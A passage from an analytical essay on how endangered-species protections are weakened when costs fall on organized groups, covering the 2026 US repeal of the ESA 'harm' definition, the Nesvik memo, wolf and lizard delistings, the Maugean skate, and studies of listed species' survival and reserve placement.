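In April 2025, the two wildlife agencies proposed deleting the definition. They allowed 30 days for comments, received about 358,000 and held no public hearings. They published the final rule on July 14, 2026, and it took effect on September 14. They did not replace the definition.

The agencies update Scalia's dissent, arguing that a word in a list takes its meaning from the words around it, and that Congress dealt with habitat in other parts of the Act. Section 5 lets the government buy land for wildlife, and section 7 forbids federal agencies to destroy critical habitat. The section 7 ban would have been odd if the ban on take already stopped everyone from damaging habitat. The Act also forbids people to possess or sell animals "taken in violation" of it, which makes sense for a bird somebody shot but hardly for one that starved after its forest was felled.

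Opponents of the repeal answer from the same text that "kill" and "wound" can describe accidents, as the *Sweet Home* majority pointed out, so the neighboring words do not all imply a deliberate attack. Congress has amended the Act since 1995 without changing the definition of take. *Loper Bright* also left earlier decisions based on *Chevron* standing as precedents, and the states suing over the repeal argue in a complaint published by the California Attorney General that it contradicts Supreme Court precedent. The agencies reply that *Sweet Home* held that the old definition was permissible, not that it was the only permissible one. They suggest that the permits have a different use, such as covering a crew that fishes for an unprotected kind of salmon and inevitably nets some of a protected kind.

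O'Connor's remark helps the government, since it implies that the agencies may choose a narrower definition. But the agencies go further and argue that the law requires the narrower definition, and that they therefore did not have to study the rule's environmental effects. If the courts agree that the narrow reading is the single best one, a later president could not restore the old definition by regulation and would need Congress to change the law.

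The agencies say that economic effects are not their reason for the repeal, but they estimate that it will save $361 million or $521 million a year, depending on the discount rate. Most of the savings come from landowners no longer having to plan, negotiate and pay for measures to protect habitat. That is between $1 and $1.60 a year per US resident. The estimate may leave out profit from projects that nobody attempted because of the rule, but even several times the estimated savings would be small for the country. The rule could still be expensive for a rancher or builder with a listed animal on their property.

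Other officials have been more open about the cost to landowners. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Department of the Interior Restores Clear ESA Enforcement* (2026) announces that protections "remain in place" while burdens on landowners fall. NPR's *Environmental groups sue government to stop a big change* (2026) reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum praised the repeal for respecting private property.

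The repeal stood to hurt an industry, built up over decades, that restores habitat and sells credits to developers who need to offset damage. According to comments on the proposal, investors had already spent about $483 million on habitat for listed species, and the prospect of repeal had held up another $300 million. The agencies called the industry's income "regulatory rents" from a rule that should never have existed, and gave it little or no weight. Existing permits remain valid, but the agencies note that a holder who no longer needs one may give it up and stop paying for the habitat.

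### The memo on unintended killing

On the day the repeal took effect, Brian Nesvik, the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service, sent staff a memo on how to apply it. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Directive Would Allow Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026), staff are to treat conduct as take only if it meets four conditions: it must be an action rather than a failure to act, it must be aimed at an animal, its effect must be direct and immediate, and it must harm a particular animal rather than a population in general.

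"Felling a tree is not a take of the bats roosting in it", Nesvik explains in the memo, unless the purpose is to kill or capture them. A ship that accidentally hits a whale has not taken it either, because nobody steered it at the whale. The test is whether someone meant to act on the animal itself, Fortozo (2026) reports in *USFWS clarifies ESA ‘take’ interpretation*. A hunter who deliberately shoots a protected wolf has therefore taken it, whatever species the hunter thought it was, though whether the hunter recognized it matters for criminal liability.

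This reaches much further than habitat. The Center for Biological Diversity, which is suing over the repeal, regards the memo as a large step beyond the July rule. But the rule's explanation had already adopted Scalia's reading of take as a whole, as the law firm Holland & Hart's *ESA "Harm" Rescission* (2026) pointed out in July. According to ABC News' *Trump administration allows inadvertent killing of endangered species* (2026), experts told the Associated Press that timber companies could now log a forest knowing that they would probably kill protected birds in the trees. Dan Ashe, who led the Fish and Wildlife Service under President Obama, said that the new reading frees people from responsibility even for deaths they could easily predict.

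The Interior Department responded that the ban still covers harassing, hunting, killing and other conduct. Its statement lists nine of the Act's ten verbs and leaves out "harm".

The memo is legally weaker than the repeal, because the challengers in *Sweet Home* also argued that take must be deliberate, and the majority rejected that argument. The memo also does not bind judges, and the Act lets citizens sue private companies as well as federal agencies, so a company that relies on Nesvik's reading could still lose in court. But lawsuits require money and evidence, and a logger working alone on private land is unlikely to face one unless government inspectors investigate.

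The courts had not settled either question by mid-October 2026. Twenty-one attorneys general and several conservation groups had sued, and on October 7 the Justice Department asked judges in California and South Carolina to decide four of the cases in its favor without a trial. Fortozo (2026), in *DOJ defends rule rescinding 'harm' definition*, quotes a senior department official who defended the repeal as a way to "protect economic growth".

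Two large protections remain. Federal agencies must still go through consultation, and states can apply stricter laws. Owls in a private forest in California may therefore be better protected than owls in a state that relied on the federal rule.

### Rules that give cost more weight

The repeal was one of several changes to the Act's regulations. Holland & Hart's *Recent Protected-Wildlife Developments* (2026) sets out where each stood in August 2026:

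| Subject | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Final; in force September 14 | Damaging habitat is no longer take |
| Threatened species | Final; in force August 20 | Newly listed threatened species no longer get the full protection of endangered ones automatically |
| Critical habitat | Final; in force August 20 | The Fish and Wildlife Service must leave out land where it finds that the benefits of doing so are greater |
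| Listing decisions | Proposed in November 2025; final rule expected by the end of 2026 | The regulations would no longer forbid "reference to possible economic or other impacts" |
| Consultation | Proposed in November 2025; final rule expected by the end of 2026 | The wildlife agencies could no longer require measures that offset a project's damage |

The critical habitat rule gives cost the largest role in decisions. The Act has long required the agencies to consider economic effects when they map these areas, but they could still protect an area despite those effects. Now, if a company or a county supplies credible evidence of a meaningful economic loss, the Fish and Wildlife Service must analyze that evidence and exclude the land if the benefits of exclusion outweigh those of protection. The Act still prohibits an exclusion that would cause the species to die out.

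Under the proposed listing rule, officials could publish the cost of listing a species next to their decision, but they could not lawfully refuse to list it because of that cost. The Act requires them to decide "solely" on scientific and commercial data, and a regulation cannot change the Act. The published figures might still matter politically, because opponents could quote them.

The rule on threatened species could affect animals that have waited years for a listing. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Guts Protections for Threatened Wildlife, Critical Habitat* (2026) names the monarch butterfly and the alligator snapping turtle among those at risk. The Fish and Wildlife Service will now write a separate rule for each newly listed threatened species, as the National Marine Fisheries Service has always done. These rules could fit each species better, or they could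 include exceptions for nearby industries.

Much of this has happened before. The first Trump administration ended automatic protection for threatened species, the Biden administration restored it, and the second Trump administration has removed it again. The critical habitat rule has a similar history. These changes followed changes in control of the White House, not rises and falls in the cost of protecting species. Ordinary work under the Act also continued. On July 21, the day it published the last two final rules, the Fish and Wildlife Service listed a skink and two snakes from Florida as endangered.

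In December 2025, the House of Representatives passed a permitting bill, the SPEED Act, by 221 votes to 196 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would narrow the environmental reviews that agencies carry out before approving projects and would give opponents 150 days to sue. It would not change the ban on take or the duty to consult. But conservation groups often learn from environmental reviews what a project will do to wildlife, so narrower reviews would leave them with less evidence to use in court.

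### Removing one species from the list

A change to a general rule affects hundreds of species and draws hundreds of thousands of public comments. Removing a single animal from the endangered species list meets less opposition, and Congress first did this in 2011, with the gray wolf.

The government had brought wolves back to the northern Rocky Mountains in the mid-1990s. It set a recovery goal of at least 300 wolves and 30 breeding pairs, which the population met by 2002. By the end of 2010 there were more than 1,600 wolves. The Fish and Wildlife Service had taken the wolves in Idaho and Montana off the endangered species list in 2009 but kept Wyoming's on it, because it considered the state's management plan too weak. In August 2010 a federal judge, Donald Molloy, ruled that the Endangered Species Act did not allow the agency to protect only part of a single population, and put the Idaho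 and Montana wolves back on the list.

Senator Jon Tester of Montana, a Democrat facing a close election, and Representative Mike Simpson of Idaho, a Republican, then added a paragraph to the federal budget bill of April 2011. It ordered the agency to reissue the 2009 rule within 60 days, regardless of any other law, and barred courts from reviewing it. Congress had used a spending bill in much the same way for the Tellico Dam. Molloy objected to the method but upheld the provision, and an appeals court also upheld it in 2012.

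Ranchers wanted the change because wolves killed a few hundred of the region's cattle and sheep a year, and hunters wanted it because wolves eat elk. But cost only partly explains the change, because before Congress became involved the agency had already concluded that the wolves no longer needed the Act. The court had objected to the boundary the agency had drawn, not to its count of wolves. Idaho and Montana opened hunting seasons, but the western states still had about 2,800 wolves at the end of 2022. Congress had barred court challenges to the rule, however, so nobody could have used one to correct the agency if it had been wrong.

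The dunes sagebrush lizard lives only among low oak shrubs on sand dunes in southeastern New Mexico and western Texas, above the Permian Basin, the most productive oil field in the United States. Roads, well pads and mines that dig sand for fracking break up the dunes. The Fish and Wildlife Service proposed to list the lizard in 2010 but withdrew the proposal in 2012, relying on voluntary agreements with landowners and oil companies. In May 2024 the agency found the lizard functionally extinct in 47 percent of its range, decided that the agreements had not been enough, and listed it as endangered.

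Texas sued that September, and its attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the listing an attack on the state's oil and gas industry. In 2026 a court approved a settlement that removed the lizard from the list, about two years after it was added. Ordinarily, to delist a species, the agency must publish a proposal, take comments and show from scientific data that the animal no longer qualifies. A settlement can avoid much of this if the government no longer wants to defend its decision, because then neither side in the lawsuit is defending the listing.

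### Wolves in Europe and a skate in Tasmania

The European Union protects wildlife mainly through its 1992 Habitats Directive. In most of the EU, the directive gave wolves its strictest protection, allowing people to kill them only in exceptional cases. The wolf population grew from about 11,000 in 2012 to about 20,000 in 2023. Wolves now kill at least 65,000 farm animals a year, most of them sheep. These losses amount to well under one in a thousand of the EU's sheep, and governments pay about €19 million a year in compensation, but a single attack can ruin a small flock.

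Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, lost a pony to a wolf in 2022. The following year she argued that packs had become a real danger to livestock in some regions. Before the EU could weaken the wolf's protection under its Habitats Directive, it had to get the animal's status lowered under the Bern Convention, a wider European treaty, which it did in December 2024. The European Parliament then approved the change to the directive by 371 votes to 162, and it took effect in July 2025. Member states may now allow wolf hunting or keep the stricter rules.

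Both recovery and cost played a part, and the Commission cited both. Wolves have recovered in Europe as a whole, but unevenly. In their last full reports before the change, member states rated the wolf's condition as favorable in fewer than half of their regional assessments. Many conservation scientists considered the change premature and recommended fences and guard dogs, which reduce livestock losses without killing wolves.

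In Australia the government acted to save jobs. The Maugean skate, a relative of the rays, is now known only from Macquarie Harbour on Tasmania's west coast, where companies raise salmon in pens. Waste from the salmon uses up oxygen in the deep water where the skate lives. Surveys found that the skate's numbers nearly halved between 2014 and 2021, and an official estimate in 2023 put the adult population at 40 to 120.

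The federal government had decided in 2012 that the farms could expand without a full environmental assessment. Australian law lets the environment minister reconsider such a decision when important new information emerges, and in 2023 conservation groups asked the minister, Tanya Plibersek, to do so because of the skate. The review was still open in March 2025, when Parliament passed a law to end it. The minister may no longer reconsider such a decision if the activity has continued for at least five years under state management. Both main parties supported the bill, which passed in two days, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called an election two days later. The harbor lies in a marginal constituency that Albanese's party then won.

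The law is written in general terms, but Albanese had promised it to the salmon industry and defended it as a way to protect workers. The government was still trying to save the skate by paying for a captive breeding program and for machinery that pumps oxygen into the harbor, and researchers reported early in 2025 that skate numbers had probably returned to their 2014 level. The government would spend tens of millions of dollars of public money on the skate but would not risk closing the farms, even though the two might have cost a similar amount. Taxpayers across the country shared the cost of helping the skate, while the cost of closing the farms would have fallen on a few towns.

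### Who bore the cost and what officials said

| Change | Who bore the cost of protection | Cost as a stated reason | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| US harm rule, 2026 | Landowners, loggers, ranchers, builders | Denied in the rule; cited by officials | Not considered |
| US gray wolf, 2011 | Ranchers and hunters | Cited by supporters | Yes, in the region concerned |
| Dunes sagebrush lizard, 2026 | Oil, gas and sand companies | Cited by Texas | No |
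| EU wolf, 2025 | Livestock farmers | Yes | Yes, but uneven |
| Maugean skate, 2025 | Salmon companies and their workers | Yes | Uncertain |

In each case the cost fell on people who shared an occupation, and often a region, and who already had trade associations and politicians to speak for them. This fits the earlier observation that concentrated costs create determined opponents. But these cases include only opponents who won. Oregon's loggers were just as well organized, and the spotted owl's forests stayed closed to them. The habitat restoration business was also organized, with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, and it lost. Organization seems nearly necessary for weakening a protection, but it does not guarantee success.

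The total cost of a protection is a poor guide to whether it will be weakened. Wolves kill a tiny fraction of Europe's sheep, and the American definition of harm cost less than $2 a person by the government's own estimate. The industries affected also found a route that needed only a few people's consent, or attached their request to a bill Congress had to pass, and Texas needed only a willing opponent in court.

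The changes differ most in what happens if the species declines afterwards. EU countries that allow wolf hunting must still keep the population in good condition, and in July 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Spanish region could not open a hunt while the wolf's status in Spain was unfavorable. The protection can therefore tighten again as wolves become scarcer. Nesvik's memo has no such provision, so if a logger fells a tree for its timber and kills the bats in it, the same rule applies whether they were the last of their species or a million others remain.

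## Whether listed species survive

Habitat and hunting rules matter most when they determine whether a species survives. In October 2023 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service credited the Endangered Species Act with saving 99 percent of listed species from extinction. The figure is about right as a count of survivors, but it is a poorer measure of what the law achieved, because it excludes species that vanished before the government listed them and because many of the survivors might have lasted this long anyway.

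### The count behind the 99 percent

*Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues, 2019) sets out the calculation. All four authors worked for the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns for more listings and often sues to get them. They examined 1,747 American species that were or had been on the list, leaving out those the government had listed by mistake or later reclassified.

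A species counted as lost if nobody had seen it for at least ten years, people had searched its habitat, and it faced a serious threat, such as a predator known to wipe out similar animals. It was classed as extinct if the searches showed that survival was very unlikely, and as possibly extinct if the searches were too limited to be sure. Most of these judgments came from agencies and experts who knew the species.

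| | Extinct | Possibly extinct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last seen before listing | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Last seen after listing | 4 | 22 | 26 |
| Total | 23 | 74 | 97 |

The Act could not have saved the 71 species in the first row if they were already extinct. Of the other 1,676, four are confirmed extinct, so 99.8 percent survived. If the 22 possible extinctions are real, the figure falls to 98.4 percent. It falls to 94.4 percent if the 71 are also counted as failures, on the view that the government listed them too late.

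Even the lowest of these figures is high, but extinctions take years to be reflected in any of them. A species that disappeared in 2012 could not appear in a 2019 count of extinctions that required ten years without a sighting. The 26 species lost after listing were last seen an average of 13 years after they were listed, so losses among recently listed species may take decades to show up.

### An estimate of extinctions prevented

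Greenwald and colleagues also estimate that the Act has prevented about 291 extinctions. They use a short formula:

expected extinctions = number of species × risk of extinction within 100 years × share of a century under protection

The calculation uses an extinction risk of 67 percent per century, an earlier estimate for species that IUCN classes as endangered. The average species had been listed for 25 years, so the number of extinctions expected at that risk among about 1,740 species is 1,740 × 0.67 × 0.25 ≈ 291.

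That number of species is nearly the whole list, so it seems to include most of the 97 that are probably gone. Leaving all of them out would lower the result only to 276. The assumed risk makes a much bigger difference:

| Assumed risk over a century | Extinctions expected in 25 years |
|---|---|
| 67% | 291 |
| 50% | 218 |
| 25% | 109 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 6% | 26 |

If the risk of extinction without protection were 6 percent, the expected losses would equal the 26 species that disappeared after listing, and the Act would have prevented no extinctions. A risk that low is hard to believe for species that often number only a few hundred individuals. Greenwald and colleagues consider even 67 percent cautious, because many listed species are as rare as those in IUCN's endangered and critically endangered classes. But the American list also includes threatened species, which face less immediate danger,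 so 25 or 40 percent for the whole list would not be absurd.

The formula also spreads the risk evenly over the century. If a surviving species instead had the same chance of dying out every year, a 67 percent risk over a century would mean a 24 percent risk in the first 25 years. The estimate would then rise from 291 to about 420. If most species would decline slowly and die out late in the century, the estimate would fall well below 291.

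The formula's main weakness is that it attributes every survival beyond the assumed rate to the Act, whatever the cause. A better risk figure would not fix this. Brown pelicans and peregrine falcons, for example, benefited greatly from the ban on the pesticide DDT, which was not imposed under the Act.

### The 21 species removed in 2023

In October 2023 the Fish and Wildlife Service took 21 species off the list because they were extinct: a bat, ten birds, two fish and eight freshwater mussels. For 13 of them, the last confirmed sighting came before the listing.

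| Species | Last confirmed sighting | Listed |
|---|---|---|
| Kauai nukupuu (bird) | 1899 | 1970 |
| Scioto madtom (fish) | 1957 | 1975 |
| Molokai creeper (bird) | 1963 | 1970 |
| Yellow-blossom pearly mussel | 1966 | 1985 |
| Little Mariana fruit bat | 1968 | 1984 |
| Tubercled-blossom pearly mussel | 1969 | 1976 |
| Turgid-blossom pearly mussel | 1972 | 1976 |
| Southern acornshell (mussel) | 1973 | 1993 |
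| Green-blossom pearly mussel | 1982 | 1984 |
| Bridled white-eye (bird) | 1983 | 1984 |
| Flat pigtoe (mussel) | 1984 | 1987 |
| Upland combshell (mussel) | mid-1980s | 1993 |
| Stirrupshell (mussel) | 1986 | 1987 |
| Kauai akialoa (bird) | 1969 | 1967 |
| San Marcos gambusia (fish) | 1983 | 1980 |
| Kauai ʻōʻō (bird) | 1987 | 1967 |
| Large Kauai thrush | 1987 | 1970 |
| Bachman's warbler | 1988 | 1967 |
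| Maui akepa (bird) | 1988 | 1970 |
| Maui nukupuu (bird) | 1996 | 1970 |
| Poʻouli (bird) | 2004 | 1975 |

The dates for the akialoa and the warbler come from the U.S. Department of the Interior's *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service Proposes Delisting 23 Species* (2021), which gives them more precisely. It also dates the last yellow-blossom mussel to the 1980s, so even official records differ on when some of these species disappeared.

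No endangered species law could have saved the Kauai nukupuu, which nobody had reliably seen for 71 years when the government listed it. But the poʻouli, a small honeycreeper from Maui, had been listed for about twenty years and still survived in the mid-1990s, when surveyors confirmed five or six birds. By 1997 they could find only three, each in a separate territory. *Inevitable fates?* (Smith, Ewen and colleagues, 2026) includes the poʻouli among the species whose rescuers took too long to decide what to do.

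Proving an extinction is difficult, and officials are slow to declare one. Reviewers pointed out that the poʻouli, a Hawaiian bird, is quiet and dark and lives in dense, rainy forest where even experts can miss it. In response, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Removal of 21 Species From the List of Endangered and Threatened Wildlife* (2023) cites the thousands of hours that trained observers spent in its last known area between 2006 and 2011 without finding one. The agency had proposed 23 removals, but it kept a Hawaiian herb that nobody had recorded since 1914 on the list because new surveys had found places where it might still grow.

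The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service also put off a decision on the ivory-billed woodpecker. The last agreed sighting was in April 1944, and scientists dispute the later evidence. The agency's *National Workplan to Address Downlisting and Delisting Recommendations* (2026) schedules a final decision for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. In that fiscal year, the agency also plans to propose removing five more species from the list as extinct: two Hawaiian birds, a frog and a lizard from Puerto Rico, and the Maryland darter, a fish.

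So there are several correct counts of the listed species that have died out. The government had removed 11 as extinct by 2019, and removing 21 more in 2023 brought the official total to 32. Greenwald and colleagues count 97 if possible extinctions are included, but only 26 of these disappeared after listing. They recommend keeping most of the possibly extinct species on the list, since that costs little and someone may rediscover them. Clerical errors add to the confusion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Strange Disappearance of the Tumamoc Globeberry (Updated)*, a post on a law blog, reports that the official database for a time showed the snail darter, the recovered fish of the Tellico Dam case, as extinct.

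The 99 percent figure still holds after the 2023 removals. Eight of the 21 species removed still existed when the government listed them. Together with the four extinctions confirmed earlier, that means at most 12 of 1,676 species, or 0.7 percent, went extinct after being listed.

### Species lost while waiting

Greenwald and colleagues consider 97 species lost or probably lost. Of these, 42 vanished before Congress passed the Act in 1973, roughly 29 vanished after it passed but before it covered them, and 26 vanished after listing. Greenwald and colleagues also report that 47 species died out while the government was considering whether to protect them, nearly twice as many as were lost after listing. The 99 percent figure excludes species that never reached the list.

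The Act gives officials about two years to move from a petition to a final listing. Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson (2022), in *Too few, too late*, measured how long species actually waited:

| Year of petition | Median wait | Number of petitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 5.9 years | 49 |
| 2000–2009 | 9.1 years | 203 |
| 2010–2020 | 3.0 years | 26 |

The waits were longest when the most petitions arrived, which suggests the staff could not keep up. The improvement after 2010 is probably smaller than it looks, because the study covers species listed by 2020. A species proposed in a 2015 petition could enter the data only if it was listed within five years.

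Eberhard and colleagues also looked at how rare species were when protection began. In 1985–1991, the typical newly listed animal species had about 1,000 individuals left, and the typical plant fewer than 120. For the 602 species with usable data from 1992 to 2020, the numbers were not significantly different, even though scientists had pointed out these low numbers in 1993. The true populations may have been smaller, because the team used the top of any official range, recording "between 500 and 1,000" as 1,000. Six species had no known survivors in the wild when they gained protection.

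Very small populations can die out through bad luck alone. If only four young birds survive to replace their parents, the chance that all four are the same sex is one in eight. With twenty, it is about one in half a million. Greenwald and colleagues found population estimates for 19 of the 26 species that disappeared after listing. Thirteen had started with fewer than 100 individuals, and eight of those with fewer than ten.

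The number of protected species more than quadrupled between 1985 and 2020, and Eberhard and colleagues calculate that funding per species fell by nearly half after inflation. The budget for making listing decisions dropped from $25.9 million in 2010 to $20.1 million in 2020. They found no clear link between these declines and which party was in power. These sums are tiny for the federal government, so the delay is not because the country can't afford a faster process.

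Listing has since almost stopped. By October 2026, the second Trump administration had listed only three species, the Florida skink and two snakes, all in July and all under court order, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Protects Fewest Species Ever Under Endangered Species Act* (2026). The Clinton administration listed 521 species and the Obama administration 361. The Fish and Wildlife Service also missed 39 decisions it had scheduled for the 2026 fiscal year, and in July it dropped 64 species from its plan for the next five years. *How many species in the United States warrant consideration* (Greenwald, Kemppinen and colleagues, 2026) identifies 2,204 unlisted species whose documented threats may justify protection, more than are now on the American list.

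The survival rate of listed species doesn't count species that die out without being listed. If officials list almost nothing for ten years, 99 percent of the species already on the list may still survive while others die out unprotected.

### Survival without recovery

Few listed species recover enough to leave the list. The Interior Department counted 54 recoveries by September 2021, and another 56 species had improved from endangered to threatened. By the end of 2023 there were 62 official recoveries, between 3 and 4 percent of all species ever listed. One of the latest is the wood stork, which had lost more than three-quarters of its population when the government listed it in 1984. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service took it off the list in February 2026.

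Critics think even this total is inflated. The Western Caucus Foundation, a political organization, argues in *The Endangered Species Act at 50* (2023) that more than half of the 62 species left the list mainly because the original data had underestimated how common they were. If so, fewer than 31 of the recoveries are genuine. The survival rate would hardly change, but a few of the surviving species would never have been in much danger.

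Supporters reply that species need longer to recover than the Act has been in force. Greenwald and colleagues cite a study of listed birds that had been protected for 36 years on average, compared with the 63 years expected for recovery in their official plans. This is a fair defense against the charge that only a few percent of listed species have recovered, but it also means that most are still rare and still depend on people's care.

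### Comparing listed species with unlisted ones

To measure the effect of listing, researchers need to know what would have happened to the same species without it. Raw extinction totals can't show this because there are far more unlisted species than listed ones. Of 108 American species known to have died out in the first 21 years of the Act, 85 were unlisted. Comparing the average listed species with the average unlisted one doesn't work either, because listed species are usually in worse trouble to begin with.

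Ferraro, McIntosh and Ospina (2006) dealt with this in *The Effectiveness of Listing under the U.S. Endangered Species Act* by matching each listed species with the four most similar unlisted ones. Their working paper, which became a journal article in 2007, covers 135 listed and 295 unlisted vertebrates, all in some danger in 1993. To find matches, they compared the type and size of the animal, how endangered it was in 1993, how much scientists had published about it, and how politicians from its home states had voted on the environment. They checked how each species' status had changed by 2004 on a scale from 0 (extinct) to 5 (secure), compiled by the conservation organization NatureServe.

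| Group | Species | Change in score compared with similar unlisted species |
|---|---|---|
| All listed species | 135 | Close to zero |
| Listed, with substantial funding | 34 | 0.41 to 0.52 higher |
| Listed, with little or no funding | 101 | 0.16 to 0.22 lower |

On average, listing made no measurable difference. Species in the best-funded quarter, which received 95 percent of the money, did better than they would have unlisted, and the rest did worse. Ferraro and colleagues suspect that landowners are part of the reason. A landowner who finds a protected woodpecker in a stand of pines may fell the trees before an inspector hears about it, and a listing without money brings few inspectors. Studies of red-cockaded woodpeckers and pygmy owls found patterns consistent with this. If the explanation is right, the 2026 repeal of the harm definition removes some of the motive for destroying habitat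 as well as the protection.

The finding that unfunded listing does harm is fragile, because an unmeasured factor that doubled a declining species' odds of being listed would be enough to explain it. The finding that funded listing helps could withstand a factor that changed the odds of listing fivefold. But when Ferraro and colleagues used recent population trends instead of the endangerment scores, they could no longer distinguish the benefit from zero. They also had no well-funded unlisted species to compare, so they could not tell whether money would have worked as well without the law. Their scores mostly track how endangered a living species is, so a law could prevent extinctions without improving the scores much.

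Other researchers have found that money matters less. In *Protecting Endangered Species*, Gibbs and Currie (2012) found only very weak links between the progress of 1,179 listed species and federal funding, recovery plans and critical habitat. They relied on the government's own status reports, which Ferraro and colleagues consider too subjective.

Smith and colleagues used a wider sample, which makes it possible to separate the effect of legal protection from that of practical help. They identified every bird and mammal species in the world that had fallen below 50 wild individuals since 1950, long enough ago for the outcome to be clear. Of these 141 species, 51 received direct help, such as predator control, nest boxes or captive breeding.

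| | Recovered to 100 or more | Extinct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct help (51 species) | 31 (61%) | 6 (12%) |
| No direct help (90 species) | 2 (2%) | 33 (37%) |

On their own, laws, park designations and public campaigns had no detectable link to recovery. They may have lowered the risk of extinction, but the evidence was too weak to confirm it. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that conservationists may have chosen species they knew how to help, which would make the help look more effective than it was. Even so, the results suggest that small populations are not doomed. The Mauritius kestrel recovered from four wild birds to several hundred, although it has declined again since the 1990s.

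Together with Ferraro and colleagues' results, this suggests that a legal ban on harm does rather little for a very rare species unless somebody also pays people to look after it. Even if everyone obeys the ban, the species may still face other threats, such as rats eating its eggs.

### Extinctions prevented worldwide

Conservation outside the United States has also kept species alive. Bolam and colleagues (2021), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, asked experts which species would have died out without conservation. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. They estimated that conservation had prevented 21 to 32 bird extinctions and 7 to 16 mammal extinctions since 1993.

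Ten birds and five mammals died out in that period, or very probably did. Without conservation, 43 to 63 would have died out, which is 2.9 to 4.2 times as many. Unlike the estimate of 291, this one rests on judgments about particular species and the threats they faced. The experts could still be wrong, and people who know a species well may be inclined to believe that conservation helped it. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* argues that the estimate is almost certainly too low, because it includes only the clearest cases and leaves out species that received help before becoming critically rare.

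Preventing extinctions has not stopped the general decline. In *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species*, Simkins, Sutherland and colleagues (2025) reviewed IUCN's records for 67,217 animal species and found that six times as many had moved closer to extinction as had moved away from it. Nearly all the species that improved had some conservation work in place, but very few had fully recovered. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* describes an earlier analysis of land vertebrates, in which 68 of 928 changes in status between 1980 and 2008 were improvements, all but four of them due to conservation.

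People thus seem much better at saving the last few members of a species than at keeping species common. If the hope is only for survival, the first ability is the relevant one, but it depends on someone noticing in time.

### Species whose protection was expensive

None of these studies sorts species by how much their protection cost, so the 99 percent figure is little evidence of whether protection holds when it becomes expensive. Most listed species have probably been fairly cheap to protect, since the Act seldom stops a project. *The Cost of Species Protection*, a study of land sales and building permits, compares parcels with the same history of protection and finds that the Act slightly raised the average price of residential and vacant land. Some owners may still have lost heavily, but the average suggests that the Act does not regularly impose large costs.

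If only a few species are expensive to protect, they could die out at a high rate without much effect on the overall survival rate. Suppose that 50 of the 1,676 species were very expensive to protect, and that ten of those died out along with two of the others. One in five of the expensive species would be gone, but the overall survival rate would still be 99.3 percent.

Some of the data for a better test exist. When the Fish and Wildlife Service ranks species for funding, it records whether each one conflicts with development, so researchers could compare survival rates between species with and without a conflict. They would have to control for funding, because Ferraro and colleagues note that species in conflict with development receive substantially more of it. If those species survived at a high rate, the reason might be that the law protected them despite the conflict, or only that they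 received more money.

Individual cases are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The snail darter survived after its river lost protection, while the northern spotted owl is declining in forests that are still protected. Greenwald and colleagues name four species that had at least 100 individuals when the government listed them and later died out, or probably did, because nobody did enough to save them. One was the dusky seaside sparrow, which lived in marshes near Cape Canaveral, Florida. People flooded some of the marshes to control mosquitoes and drained others for pasture and a highway, and the last sparrow died in captivity in 1987.

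## Whether low cost is enough to secure protection

Christiano and Nesov expect a powerful agent to save a weaker species if doing so takes a small enough share of its resources. People don't reliably behave this way. Species they could save for very little often die out, sometimes because nobody acted in time and sometimes because the cost, though small in total, fell on a few people who resisted. Most parks keep their protection, which seems to support the more hopeful view, but governments have usually put them where protection costs little.

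### Reserves on land that few people wanted

Conservationists have long complained that parks protect "rock and ice". Joppa and Pfaff (2009) tested this in 147 countries in *High and Far*. They divided each country into one-kilometer squares and checked whether terrain and location predicted which squares were protected.

| Feature of the land | Countries where reserves have more of it | Countries where reserves have less of it |
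|---|---|---|
| Distance from roads | 108 | 26 |
| Distance from cities | 107 | 33 |
| Steep slopes | 107 | 25 |
| High elevation | 88 | 52 |
| Poor soil for crops | 76 | 56 |

The remaining countries showed no significant pattern, and the result for soil could be due to chance. In the median country, the likelihood of ending up in a reserve, predicted from such features alone, was three times as high for protected land as for unprotected land. The strictest reserves tended to lie on even higher and steeper ground. Exceptions include the many US National Wildlife Refuges that protect breeding birds on low, productive land.

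Reserves created since then follow the same pattern. *Bias in protected-area location and its effects on long-term aspirations of biodiversity conventions* (Venter et al., 2018) found that the reserves added between 2004 and 2014 adequately covered 85 more threatened vertebrate species, and that better-chosen sites could have covered 2,553 for the same cost.

Beacham's *Conserving What's Left* offers a political explanation. Large farming, logging and mining interests fight parks on good land because they have a lot to lose, and they resist less when the park is on a mountainside. Beacham tracked the protection of 846 ecoregions, areas with distinct natural communities, from 1992 to 2020. Within a country, ecoregions better suited to crops got less protection. The effect was modest. For a typical difference in suitability, the more suitable ecoregion had about 1.5 percentage points less protection,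 when the average ecoregion was 21 percent protected. Comparing whole ecoregions probably misses part of the bias, because a government can still choose the steepest corner of a fertile one.

Steep, remote land often keeps its forest even without protection, so *Global protected area impacts* (Joppa and Pfaff, 2010) compared protected land with unprotected land of similar terrain and remoteness. Protection still reduced clearing in 75 percent of countries, but in about 80 percent of countries, accounting for terrain and remoteness cut its apparent benefit by at least half.

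The choice of sites also makes protection look more resistant to cost than it is. Most reserves have never faced a serious offer for their land, so their survival is weak evidence of what would happen if they did. Even the expensive reserves are a misleading sample, because governments create them only where support is unusually strong.

Suppose that support for protecting a site ranges from 1 to 10, with each score equally common, and that a government protects a site only if support exceeds the cost. Of 100 sites with a cost of 8, it protects the 20 with a score of 9 or 10. If the cost then rises to 9, ten of those 20 lose protection. Someone who studied only the 20 protected sites would conclude that protection survives a cost of 9 half of the time, but only ten of all 100 sites have enough support to survive it. The databases of rollbacks have this problem, since they cover only places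 that governments once chose to protect.

### What saving threatened species would cost

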